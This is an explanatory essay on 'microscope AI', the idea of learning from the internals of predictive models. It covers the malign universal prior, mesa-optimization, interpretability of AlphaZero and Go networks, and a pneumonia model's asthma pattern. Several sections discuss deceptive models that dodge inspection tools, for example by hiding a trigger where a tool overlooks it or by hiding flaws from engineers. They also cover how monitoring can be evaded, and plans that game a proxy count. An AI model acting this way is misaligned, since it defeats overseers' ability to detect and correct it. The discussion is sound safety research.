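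Hubinger's 2020 comparison of 11 safety proposals includes a compromise called STEM AI. Developers train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and check that it isn't modelling anything else. The system could contain a lot of knowledge about proteins and little about how to deceive people. Researchers could also study it as a microscope. But much of what people know about Alzheimer's comes from patients, described in papers that people wrote, so a model trained on those papers will also learn about people.

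### Could perfect prediction be dangerous?

Hubinger also assessed the safety of microscope AI itself, dividing the question into two parts. The first, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that achieved its training objective perfectly. The second, inner alignment, is whether training will produce a model that pursues that objective.

Hubinger thought microscope AI probably failed the outer test, even though perfect prediction sounds harmless. His reason was an argument by Paul Christiano about the universal prior, a theoretical recipe for predicting anything. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay by Mark Xu, explains that the recipe includes every program that could produce the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A forecaster discards the programs that contradict the data so far and takes a weighted average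 of the remaining programs' predictions about what comes next.

Christiano argued that some short programs describe whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might want to influence other universes. They could simulate people who rely on the universal prior, reproduce those people's data correctly for years, and then change the data at a crucial moment. Because their program would have matched all the data until then, the people relying on the prior would give weight to whatever the beings wanted it to predict.

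This matters only if their program is short enough. Suppose an ordinary description of some data needs 300 bits for the laws of physics and 200 to specify where in the universe people collected the data. A description of the beings' universe might need 310 bits for its laws but only 180 to locate the data, because the beings simulate only important decision-makers. Their program would then be 490 bits long instead of 500, so it would get 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much weight. If their laws needed 330 bits, the ordinary program would have the same advantage over theirs. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

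Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument but accepted in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) that it has no obvious logical flaw. However, it works only if the beings' universe is simple and produces life fairly early, and if the beings have vast computing power and care greatly about universes they can never visit. Their program also loses weight as time passes without an intervention. Wyeth guessed that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

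Hubinger noted another limit. No computer can calculate the universal prior, and approximations that a computer can run might be completely fine. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that the beings inside the programs can't calculate it either, so it is unclear how they could simulate anybody who uses it.

The argument gives little reason to worry about a real network trained on medical papers. A more practical version came up in the comments on Wyeth's post, where one commenter proposed considering only programs of limited length and running time. Another replied that the best of these programs might itself be a clever predictor, possibly with goals of its own. This is the familiar worry about mesa-optimizers, and it doesn't depend on other universes.

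### When does prediction become search?

For inner alignment, Hubinger proposed avoiding mesa-optimizers altogether. Researchers would inspect the model for any optimization and stop if they found it, so they would not have to decide whether a mesa-optimizer had good goals. But he doubted that anyone could separate optimization from modelling, since a good model of the world should be able to answer questions like "what is the best action for agent A to take?"

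Suppose a text says that a delivery driver always takes the shortest round trip, and the model has to predict how many kilometres she drove. She leaves the depot, visits streets A, B and C in some order and returns. The text gives the distances in kilometres:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| A | | 2 | 6 |
| B | | | 5 |

Ignoring direction, there are three trips. Depot–A–B–C–depot is 4 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 14 kilometres, depot–B–A–C–depot is 17, and depot–A–C–B–depot is 21. The right prediction is 14, and the obvious way to reach it is to work out all three lengths and choose the smallest. Doing so is optimization, even though the model's task was only to predict the next word. With ten streets there would be 1,814,400 trips, too many for the training texts to have covered every case.

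The model could also use a shortcut, such as always sending the driver to the nearest unvisited street. That route goes from the depot to C, B, A and back, which is again 14 kilometres. The shortcut never compares whole trips, so an inspector looking for search might not flag it. But it does choose the smallest distance at each step, and the inspector would have to decide whether that counts as search.

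Hubinger listed three ways to avoid the problem. Developers could rule out questions of this kind, make sure the model estimates the answers without optimizing, or find some way to show that the optimization is safe. Ruling the questions out would make a microscope much less useful, because companies, animals and doctors all try to achieve things, and a model that can't work out what they will do would lack much of what people want to know.

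The driver example suggests that the third option is the most promising. The model searches for the driver's best route, and the search produces an accurate number. The same ability would become dangerous if the model used it to choose its own outputs for their effects. An inspector therefore needs to find out what the model uses search for, which is harder than finding out whether it searches at all.

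### Catching a model that hides

Inspection is also less reliable if the model is trying to pass it. In late 2019, Barnett gave a reason to doubt inspection tools, while allowing that they could still help catch deception. In Barnett's account, a tool turns the network into a description, which an overseer reads to judge whether the model is deceptive. The description has to be short enough to read, so the tool must leave things out.

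Barnett imagined a network that recognises cars and has a separate branch for dim light. The tool omits this branch because it looks like a harmless way to handle pictures taken in the evening. But if the developers plan to use the network at night, a deceptive network could treat darkness as the signal that training is over and start to behave differently. If it understood the tool, it could put its trigger where the tool would ignore it.

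A much better tool might detect the branch. Barnett replied that a tool clever enough to outwit the model would hardly need an overseer, and that training a single system to detect deception directly might work better. Barnett admitted that a weakness of this alternative is that nobody can train a human overseer that way. Shah asked what examples of deception such a detector would learn from, and why it would work on real models.

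Hubinger accepted that tools would probably fail against a model that was already deceptive. He wanted people to use them throughout training to prevent one from developing. He argued that a model has to stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, so an overseer who notices the loss of myopia can prevent the deception. Shah agreed that this could be much easier if deception developed gradually. Barnett thought Hubinger was too pessimistic about catching deception afterwards, at least when the model was not much smarter than its overseer.

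Olah's team was already working on model diffing, which might help with Hubinger's plan. Hubinger describes it as a systematic way to compare models and find which high-level concepts differ between them. An overseer could use it to compare a model with its earlier versions and look only at what had changed.

How much inspection helps also depends on how common deceptive models are. Suppose a check catches 90% of deceptive models and never rejects an honest one, and developers discard every model that fails and train another. If one training run in ten produces a deceptive model, about 1% of the models that pass will be deceptive. If nine runs in ten do, about 47% will be. So even with this check, developers need a training method that rarely produces deceptive models.

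A deceptive model would be a problem for microscope AI even if it never acted. Someone studying it to learn the cause of a disease might find what the model had arranged for them to find. An outside experiment could expose a false claim about a drug, but not everything people want to learn from a model is so easy to test.

### Relying on simplicity

In 2021 Hubinger restated the proposal as a "training story", an account of what kind of model developers want and why they expect training to produce it. A comment titled *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* quotes his story in full. The desired model consists of a world model and a pure predictor. It predicts data using concepts that people can understand, and does not reason about how its predictions affect the world or try to optimize anything over the world.

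It is better to test whether a model optimizes something over the world than to test for any optimization at all, which was the target in 2020. A model that works out a driver's shortest route would fail the 2020 test, even though it doesn't optimize anything over the world.

The training story also gives a reason to expect success. Training tends to favour simple algorithms, so it should find a pure predictor with understandable concepts if that is the simplest algorithm that predicts the data well. Developers then inspect the model mainly to confirm that this has happened, and can stop if it hasn't.

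Hubinger had used simplicity to reach a less comforting conclusion in the discussion under John_Maxwell's post. He argued that a predictor has to model itself if the data contain enough information about it. Storing its prediction method twice, once for use and once as a fact about the world, would be wasteful, so training should merge the two copies. The predictor would then identify with the thing it was modelling. John_Maxwell doubted this. He saw no reason why a predictor should recognise its own machinery, since people don't understand how brains work merely by having one.

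The two uses of simplicity don't contradict each other, since a system can have a model of itself without having goals. But a system that can identify its own predictions is closer to being able to choose them for their effects. People have to find out by experiment whether the simplest good predictor is also safe.

### What is inside a text predictor?

By 2023 Hubinger was fairly optimistic about predictors compared with the alternatives. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that predictors present the easiest inner alignment problem he and his co-authors know of, because prediction is such a simple objective. They are more concerned about what a model predicts. If a model predicts that a text comes from a malign AI, it will continue the text as that AI would, so Hubinger and his co-authors want to steer models towards predicting humans.

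Microscope AI doesn't require the model to continue any text, which removes most of this danger. But a model that can imitate a schemer must contain some representation of how schemers think. An inspector who finds signs of scheming therefore has to work out whether the model is representing somebody else's plan or making its own, as with the delivery driver.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tracing a language model's steps found a small, harmless case of planning. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet, it activated possible rhyme words, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line, then wrote a line that led up to one of them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line with a different ending. So a system that produces one word at a time can choose a word to prepare for a later one.

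This shows that a model can aim at something within a text, which is much less than having aims in the world. Anthropic had also trained this model to be an assistant after it learned to predict text, so the experiment can't show how much of the planning came from prediction alone. A better test for microscope AI would look for the same planning in a model before that further training.

The neuron studies of 2026 don't settle the question either. They describe what individual neurons respond to and contribute, but a process that compares several plans would probably involve many neurons. Each neuron could have a harmless-sounding label, such as "distance" or "smaller than", and an inspector would still have to work out what they were doing together.

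Research on detecting deception from a model's internals has made some progress. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that these methods can find knowledge that a model has but does not express. They also reduce the need for a separate monitor as capable as the model, because they use the model's own representations. FAR.AI's early results suggest that the methods are fairly robust to adversarial pressure, which was Barnett's main concern. But FAR.AI also thinks the area needs far more research, and that AI companies should be more open about how they detect deception now.

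## Can people use the insight without bringing agents back?

Knowledge about a disease doesn't cure anyone until a doctor, a company or a program acts on it. Microscope AI stops the network from acting, but it doesn't limit what people build around the network or what they do with the findings. In the version evhub described, even the final step, acting on the findings, could happen without a person.

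### A search for the best plan

Byrnes had suggested an interface that searches for a path to a desired result through the causes and effects extracted from a network. Hubinger welcomed the idea, but neither discussed whether a system with such a search would still be a microscope.

Suppose a health ministry wants fewer recorded cases of measles. Researchers have extracted a map of causes from a network. The map covers ten measures the ministry could take, such as vaccinating in schools, paying clinics to stay open late or closing some testing laboratories. A plan is a sequence of five different measures, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 possible plans. The interface predicts the number of recorded cases under each plan and displays the plan with the lowest number, and an official clicks "approve".

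This program does everything an agent does before it acts. It generates possible actions, predicts their results, compares them with a goal and picks one. Karnofsky described this calculation in 2012 as the step that tools and agents share. The ministry could later turn the program into an agent, without changing the search, by adding a few lines of code that carry out the top plan automatically.

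The official can still veto a bad plan, and may know things that are missing from the map, such as that the nurses are about to strike. But the official sees only one of the 30,240 plans. Reading them all at a minute each would take 504 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

The official's veto is also less reliable than it seems. An official would probably notice that closing laboratories lowers the number of recorded measles cases without preventing measles. But the official might not notice that a longer reporting form, the fourth step of another plan, has the same effect because busy doctors won't fill it in. The program ranks plans by the number of recorded cases, so plans that distort the count score well even though the program isn't trying to fool anyone. If the official keeps rejecting obviously bad plans and asking for the next one, any bad plan that gets through will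 be one whose flaw the official couldn't see.

This is still better than handing the problem to a trained agent. If people build the interface by hand, as Byrnes wanted, the goal is a line of code that engineers wrote and can change. They can also examine each link in the map and forbid plans that work by changing how cases are counted, though they can't forbid tricks they haven't thought of.

A more cautious interface would answer only questions like "what would happen if we vaccinated in schools?" and leave the planning to people, which would be much slower. The software can't enforce this, however, because anyone who can submit one such question can write a loop that submits 30,240 of them and keeps the best answer. How people use the interface therefore determines whether it plans, just as how they use a network determines whether it is a microscope.

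Byrnes also noticed that people who expect brain-computer interfaces to make AI safer seemed to be counting on something vaguely like microscope AI, though he hadn't found a detailed discussion of it. The hope in both cases is that people will understand more and so make better plans themselves. Carter and Nielsen had wanted much the same from their font tool. This version of microscope AI most clearly avoids bringing agents back, but it only works for knowledge a person can absorb.

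Forum writers were still proposing similar interfaces in 2025. One idea was for a language model to show what percentages and types of people would give each answer to a question, instead of composing its own answer. Another was to train a model in layers. The bottom layer would only predict text, and would infer a profile of each author that people could study to learn about the world. Higher layers would add truthfulness and then good behaviour. Both ideas partly revive the separation of knowledge from action, since people could consult what a model has learned about human writing without asking for its advice. But the percentages would come from the model's predictions rather than from examining its internals, and most users of the layered model would talk to an assistant at the top.

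### A true pattern that could have killed people

People can also go wrong when they make every decision themselves, because a fact about the data may be a poor guide to action. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes the best example, which comes from medicine, not from the 2019 debate.

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, trained the most accurate model, a neural network. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

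A friend of Caruana's at another university was training a different system on the same data. It was less accurate, but it produced rules that people could read. One rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but they could see why the rule might hold. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and usually have a doctor already, so they get help early. Hospitals then treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. In the Microsoft Research podcast *Making intelligence intelligible with Dr. Rich Caruana* (2018), Caruana says that the asthmatics were almost half as likely to die as other patients.

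So the pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

Some invented figures show how a perfectly accurate prediction can lead to this. Suppose 95% of asthmatics with pneumonia get intensive care and 5% of those die, while the other 5% stay at home and 25% of those die. The death rate among all asthmatics is then

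0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 25% = 6%

Suppose also that 11% of other patients die, and that the hospital decides to send home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. All the asthmatics now go home, where 25% of them die, so deaths per 1,000 asthmatics rise by 190, from 60 to 250. If the hospital then retrains the model on its new records, the model will correctly associate asthma with a high risk of death.

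The hospital needed to know the risk to an asthmatic who stays at home, but the model gave the risk to an asthmatic who gets the usual care. Better training on the same data would not have fixed this, because the data covered 46 features of each patient, such as age, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, but not the treatment that followed. Adding treatment records would probably not have been enough either, since the few asthmatics whom doctors had sent home were likely the least ill. An experiment could settle the question, but, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to vary patients' care just to get better data.

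The project chose logistic regression over the neural network for use on patients. Caruana assumed the network had learned the asthma pattern too, and thought he could correct that. He was more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The logistic regression model had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the number responsible and change it.

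About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on the records of 14,199 of these patients. The model adds up separate curves, each showing how the risk changes with one feature or a pair of features, so people can inspect them all. It was about as accurate as the old neural network. It had learned the asthma pattern, and it also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause and could delete or redraw those curves.

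This is good evidence for looking inside models. The accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, and people found it only because they could read one of the models. But the doctors had to supply the explanation. The asthma curve looks as trustworthy as the cancer curve, which shows the increase in risk that anyone would expect.

In the age curve, the risk of dying jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the training. They say their models are still based on correlation, and that looking inside them raises questions that need further investigation. If an engineer put such curves into Byrnes's interface as if they showed causes, the search might recommend giving people asthma to protect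 them from pneumonia.

A network trained on medical papers would probably do better than one trained on a table of patients, since papers explain why asthmatics get intensive care. But people would most want a microscope for patterns that nobody has written about, and they would need an experiment to explain those. Drug research is therefore a better use for microscopes than hospital admissions, because a company has to run a trial before it sells a drug anyway.

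Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that whether the asthma pattern is right or wrong depends on how it is used. An insurance company estimating how many of its customers will survive should use it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. So a researcher who confirms a finding and passes it on also needs to tell its users that it holds only under the treatment patients were getting at the time. On the pneumonia project, this came out at a meeting with doctors, which would not have happened if a program had acted on the model automatically.

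### Does understanding speed up AI?

Other people can also use the findings to build agents. Microscope AI needs excellent interpretability tools, and a company could use the same tools to improve the systems it sells. It may also find the knowledge inside the model useful. In 2020, Hubinger listed AI research among the jobs that microscopes might do well, and anyone who extracts a better way to design AI from a predictor can use it to design an agent.

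Olah accepted that his work would probably speed up AI and that this was a real drawback. According to evhub, he thought the speed-up depended on whether people who understood their models could design better ones than automated methods could. One such method, neural architecture search, uses a program to try many network designs. If people with that understanding could do better, AI would advance faster, but researchers would also understand the systems they were building, which Olah expected to help a great deal with safety. If they couldn't, there would be no speed-up, and people could still use interpretability for auditing.

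Raemon (Ray Arnold) called this an interesting and clever point, but was wary of it because it was clever. Perhaps nobody could ever build a general intelligence without understanding it. In that case, moderate understanding might be enough to build one but not to make it safe, and the world would have been better off with no understanding at all.

Hubinger thought this was unlikely. Evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and methods that nobody understood were already producing powerful AI. He compared the possible ways of getting to AGI to roads, some shorter and some safer, and argued that interpretability opens new, safer roads. If one of these also turns out to be the shortest, even people who care only about speed will take it.

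Events have supported Hubinger on the main point. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem even though people understood very little about how leading models work, so a lack of understanding has not kept AI weak. But more understanding might still make AI stronger, so this answers only part of Raemon's worry.

Olah replied that automated design and trial and error were so far ahead of deliberate design that he expected interpretability to bring large benefits well before it sped up AI progress. He said he would be more cautious if it already seemed to be doing so. The best example of a speed-up he could think of was a study of the checkerboard patterns that some image-generating networks leave in their pictures. Even there, he thought it striking that the gain was less in benchmark scores than in getting networks to do what people intended.

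Byrnes thought the argument confused understanding what a particular trained model has learned with understanding why a design works well. In his view, the first was great for safety, while the second did a lot for capabilities and not much for safety. Neural architecture search is an alternative only to understanding why a design works, whereas microscope AI depends on understanding what a model has learned. By this reasoning, microscope AI should do little to speed up AI development.

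Olah answered that many people expect the first kind of understanding to lead to the second. A typical machine learning experiment gives the researcher only one or two bits of information, because it shows only whether the error went up or down. Suppose there are 1,024 possible explanations for a model's weakness. An experiment that gives one bit can at best rule out half of them, so finding the right one takes at least ten experiments. A researcher who could look inside the model and see what went wrong might need only one.

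In 2019, using interpretability to improve models was mostly a hope, since trial and error was still producing better models. Most of the researchers Olah had asked wanted interpretability for this purpose, so he expected the field to grow much faster once it could help them, but also to start speeding up AI at that point. Microscope AI needs the field to grow, so it can't easily avoid this speedup.

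Some of the influence has since gone from design to understanding, as when Cammarata used other people's design improvements to make InceptionV1 easier to read. But the hope that understanding will lead to better designs remains. Goodfire, where Cammarata works, wants to replace powerful but unreliable AI with "intentionally designed systems", which is close to what Olah called deliberate design. If Goodfire succeeds, companies that build agents will have good reason to use its methods.

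### Useful or secure?

Shah thought Raemon was overcomplicating the question. Shah argued that in nearly every technical field, people build useful things by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately, and that things put together at random either fail or have side effects. The direct effect of understanding AI better, on this view, is that people build AI that does what they want. Raemon's worry required further assumptions about a dangerous middle stage and how close the field was to it, and Shah gave such indirect effects much less weight.

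Shah also pointed out that Raemon's picture leaves nobody a good option. If the dangerous stage comes before the safe one, people will reach it first and die. The best plan would be to race ahead and hope to skip the dangerous stage, or to study AI in secret and publish only once it was safe. Shah would have been less confident in all of this if AI were going to improve suddenly.

Pace replied at the end of November 2019 in a separate post, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. In most engineering, a badly made product does something stupid or breaks. But AI researchers are trying to build systems that are better than people at achieving goals, and a slightly wrong one may work against its makers. Pace compares such a system to a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers and waits for a chance to bring itself down.

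Pace describes a prison to show that seeing more doesn't always help. The staff have prisoners do jobs around the building, and some prisoners use the time to dig a tunnel. The staff begin to watch office block 17, where they reward good work and punish digging. Work there improves, and the prisoners move the tunnel to block 18. The prison has become more useful to its staff but no more secure.

Pace applies this to neural networks. People can already see every number in a network, but a harmful process could continue in any part they don't understand. Pace generally expects more understanding to be good, but cites Bostrom's argument that some discoveries can harm a civilization that isn't yet wise enough to handle them.

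By contrast, people who find the pneumonia model's asthma curve can delete or redraw it, and nothing in the model will undo the repair. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, seems to have expected the same of advanced AI. In a debate that Pace quotes, he said that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" not to have a way of correcting a system's goals when it behaved badly. Pace answers that such corrections work only if nothing powerful is exploiting the mistake. For example, by the time a government notices an intruder in its computers, the intruder is already acting against it.

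The prison example, though, assumes that the prisoners already want to escape and know which block the staff are watching. A network trained only to predict text may have no such aim. If it doesn't, a partial view of its insides is incomplete but not deceptive, and a biologist can use what is visible without worrying about the rest.

Shah's reply was similar. He agreed that people would need security if they faced a powerful system working against them, but thought they should avoid creating one. They could agree not to build very powerful AI, or to limit the types they build. They could also make each generation of AI safe enough to help design the next. Or AI might make people more capable at about the same rate as it improved, so that no system ever got far ahead of them. People would still need very reliable tests, because one failure could produce the adversary they wanted to avoid,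 but until then nothing would be trying to defeat those tests.

Microscope AI is on Shah's list of choices because it limits the type of AI that people build, but this might not be so simple. According to a reply under Pace's post, Yudkowsky also wants to avoid building adversaries, but he thinks that avoiding them is most of the problem. Designers have very little room between a system that is dangerous and one that is too limited to matter. Microscope AI faces a similar difficulty, since a network that knows only Nomic is probably safer than one trained on medical papers but far less useful.

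Shah answered that a method that worked even if avoidance proved hard would be better, but it would probably take much longer to develop, and nobody knew whether there would be time. Shah also thought that an agreement not to build AGI might be feasible if people believed AGI would probably kill everyone, but that such an agreement looked quite infeasible if everything they knew suggested that AGI would work, with some chance of failure.

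The tools that microscope AI needs could also make agents look safer, which is a serious problem for the idea. A company that can read a predictor well enough to learn medicine from it can probably also find many of an agent's faults by inspecting it. The company will then have better grounds for saying that its agent is safe to release, and less reason to give it up.

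## Has anyone since learned something new from inside a model?

About a year after evhub's post, Daniel Filan reviewed it and proposed a test for microscope AI. Go programs had been stronger than any person for several years, and anyone could download one stronger than AlphaGo. If people could learn from the insides of powerful networks, Go players had every reason to do so.

The programs had already changed human play through their moves. Players studied the programs' corner opening sequences and revised their views about which side these favoured. They also reviewed their own games using the programs' winning chances and suggested continuations. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from the programs' internals, despite some research on visualizing them. Filan wasn't sure whether anyone had tried very hard to find any.

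Filan suggested looking at the endgame in Go, which would be unusually easy to check. Late in a game, the board breaks up into areas that no longer affect each other, and mathematicians have worked out how to value each area and combine the values to find the best move. Someone inspecting a Go network would know what to look for. As far as Filan was aware, nobody knew whether the strongest programs had learned this theory or played the endgame in some other way.

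A discovery would pass Filan's test most convincingly if it was new to experts, if it came from the network's internals and not just its outputs, and if somebody other than the discoverers had checked it. The second requirement rules out some famous examples. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) mentions AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which its developers thought a human would have had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which often pushes a rook's pawn up the board to hem in a castled king. People found both ideas by watching the programs' games.

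### Looking inside Go programs

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) noted that earlier research had concentrated on the moves that Go programs play, and they used linear probes to study the internals of two Go networks. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers in one layer of a network to predict whether something is true of the position, such as whether it contains a particular pattern of stones. Using 10,000 annotated games, they found that early layers represented simple patterns, while later layers were better for predicting features taken from the annotators' language.

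So the networks had learned concepts that Go players have words for. But researchers have to choose in advance which concept a probe will test for, so this method can't find one that no player has had.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let* *People Learn*, wanted to find ideas that players lacked. They studied the part of KataGo, a free Go program, that estimates each side's chance of winning. They removed stones from the board in every possible combination and recorded how the estimate changed. For a set of stones *S*, they calculated

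*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*)

where the sum covers every subset *T* of *S*, and *v*(*T*) is White's advantage when only the stones in *T* remain out of those being studied. For two stones, this is the advantage with both, minus the advantage with each one alone, plus the advantage with neither. If those advantages are 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the two stones together are worth 0.5 more than their separate effects would suggest.

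With ten stones there are 1,024 boards to evaluate. A single position still produced roughly 100 to 250 important combinations, too many to teach, so the researchers looked for smaller groups of stones that appeared in many of them. Professional players helped them choose 50 groups to study.

Many of the results made sense to the professionals, but a few didn't. In one position, the method gave one group of three stones a value of 1.00, which favours White, and an overlapping group a value of −1.15, which favours Black. This confused the players.

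Their confusion might point to new Go knowledge or only to a mistake by the network. Boards with stones missing are unlike the positions KataGo learned from, and the researchers had to correct its estimates when one colour greatly outnumbered the other. They didn't test whether studying the groups improved anyone's play. The professionals were also co-authors, so they weren't independent judges. The study aimed to explain what the network had encoded, but its calculation uses only the network's outputs on altered boards. Neither this study nor the one with probes passes Filan's test.

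### AlphaZero's human concepts

Researchers have got further with chess. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, not the kind of predictor Hubinger had in mind, but researchers can still use it as a microscope.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, first asked whether AlphaZero had discovered the same ideas as people. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and calculated the value of many human concepts in each position, such as whether a player still had both bishops or how safe the king was. Some of these concepts came from Stockfish, a leading chess program, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. They then trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many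 stages of AlphaZero's training.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. Their accuracy usually rose over the first ten or so of the network's 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off. The researchers also worked out how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. By 128,000 steps, these values were close to those in chess books. Kramnik, who compared games between successive versions before seeing the other results, also thought that AlphaZero had first learned what pieces are worth and later become better at judging king safety.

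All of this is knowledge about AlphaZero, but the study also produced a little evidence about chess itself. Many experts consider two replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, equally good. Across four training runs, the network came to favour one reply twice and the other twice, each time giving its favourite a probability of between 86 and 93%. McGrath and colleagues thought this supported the experts' view. But the evidence came from the networks' move preferences, so finding it didn't require looking inside them.

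The researchers also tried a method that doesn't need a list of concepts. It splits the network's internal activity into recurring patterns, which people then try to interpret. Some patterns made sense, such as one showing which squares the opponent's pieces could reach, but most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to between 50 and 65% in deeper layers. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien, which sounds like the far end of Olah's curve. But the network may simply have finished using these concepts by then and no longer keep them in a form that a simple probe can read.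 Either way, the later layers look like the best place to search for something new.

McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new.

### Extracting a concept without a name

Several of the same researchers tried to do this next. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues reported the attempt in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and a 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, so they couldn't start from a list of human ideas.

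They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were only 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the disagreements were likely to involve knowledge that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it liked best and compared it with worse ones from the same search. Each position in a continuation produces a list of numbers in each layer of the network. They looked for another list, *v*, that satisfied

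*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*. Here *z*⁺ₜ is the network's list for the best continuation and *z*⁻ₜ is its list for a worse one. The dot means that matching numbers are multiplied and the results added up. The list *v* therefore represents something that the best continuation has at least as much of at every step. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. After one move, they are (5, 2, 4) in the good continuation and (3, 2, 6) in the bad one. After two moves, they are (6, 1, 3) and (2, 4, 3). The list (1, 0, 0) picks out the first number, which is higher in the good continuation both times. The second number is lower in the good continuation after two moves, and the third is lower after one. The first number might therefore represent the idea behind the good plan, though the calculation provides no name for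 that idea.

The method favors lists with few large entries, to leave out irrelevant information. But one layer the researchers studied has 16,384 numbers, so many lists will satisfy the conditions by chance. Most of the work therefore went into discarding candidates.

The researchers first checked whether another AI, the student, could learn each concept. They found more positions in which the same *v* separated good continuations from bad ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of such positions. They trained it on AlphaZero's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they report, the student learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

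They then checked for novelty by trying to rebuild each *v*, first from the main patterns in the network's representation of human games, then from those in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

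The novelty check is clever, but it measures how people have played, as represented in AlphaZero's network. Grandmasters might know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or consider it unsound.

### Four grandmasters go back to school

The final stage tested whether people could learn the concepts. Four leading grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, first solved a set of chess puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

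| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). It rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster chose to move a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of the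 four new ones afterwards.

The players called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", and their opinion is good evidence because hardly anyone alive knows more about chess. Schut and colleagues still found it difficult to explain what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. In this example, provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but AlphaZero combined them in a surprising way.

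The study is small, as the researchers stress. Each grandmaster had a different set of concepts, so only one person tested each. The new puzzles might have been easier than the old ones, although the researchers divided them at random. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the reported standard error (a measure of how far chance could have shifted the average) was 0.12. That error seems too small. Scores fell for two concepts, stayed the same for three and rose for eight, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, which gives a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain may well be more than luck, but it is less certain than the published standard error implies.

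The grandmasters may have improved without learning the concepts, and a larger study wouldn't settle whether they did. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster might start looking for strange moves. The authors accept that this could explain part of the improvement, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. They could have tested it by giving other grandmasters equally difficult AlphaZero puzzles that had nothing to do with the concepts. They made a comparison like this with the AI student, but not with people.

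It would also have shown how much AlphaZero's internals mattered. The researchers used them to find the concepts and choose the puzzles, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs. If the grandmasters had learned just as much from random puzzles taken from AlphaZero's games, the researchers wouldn't have needed to look inside.

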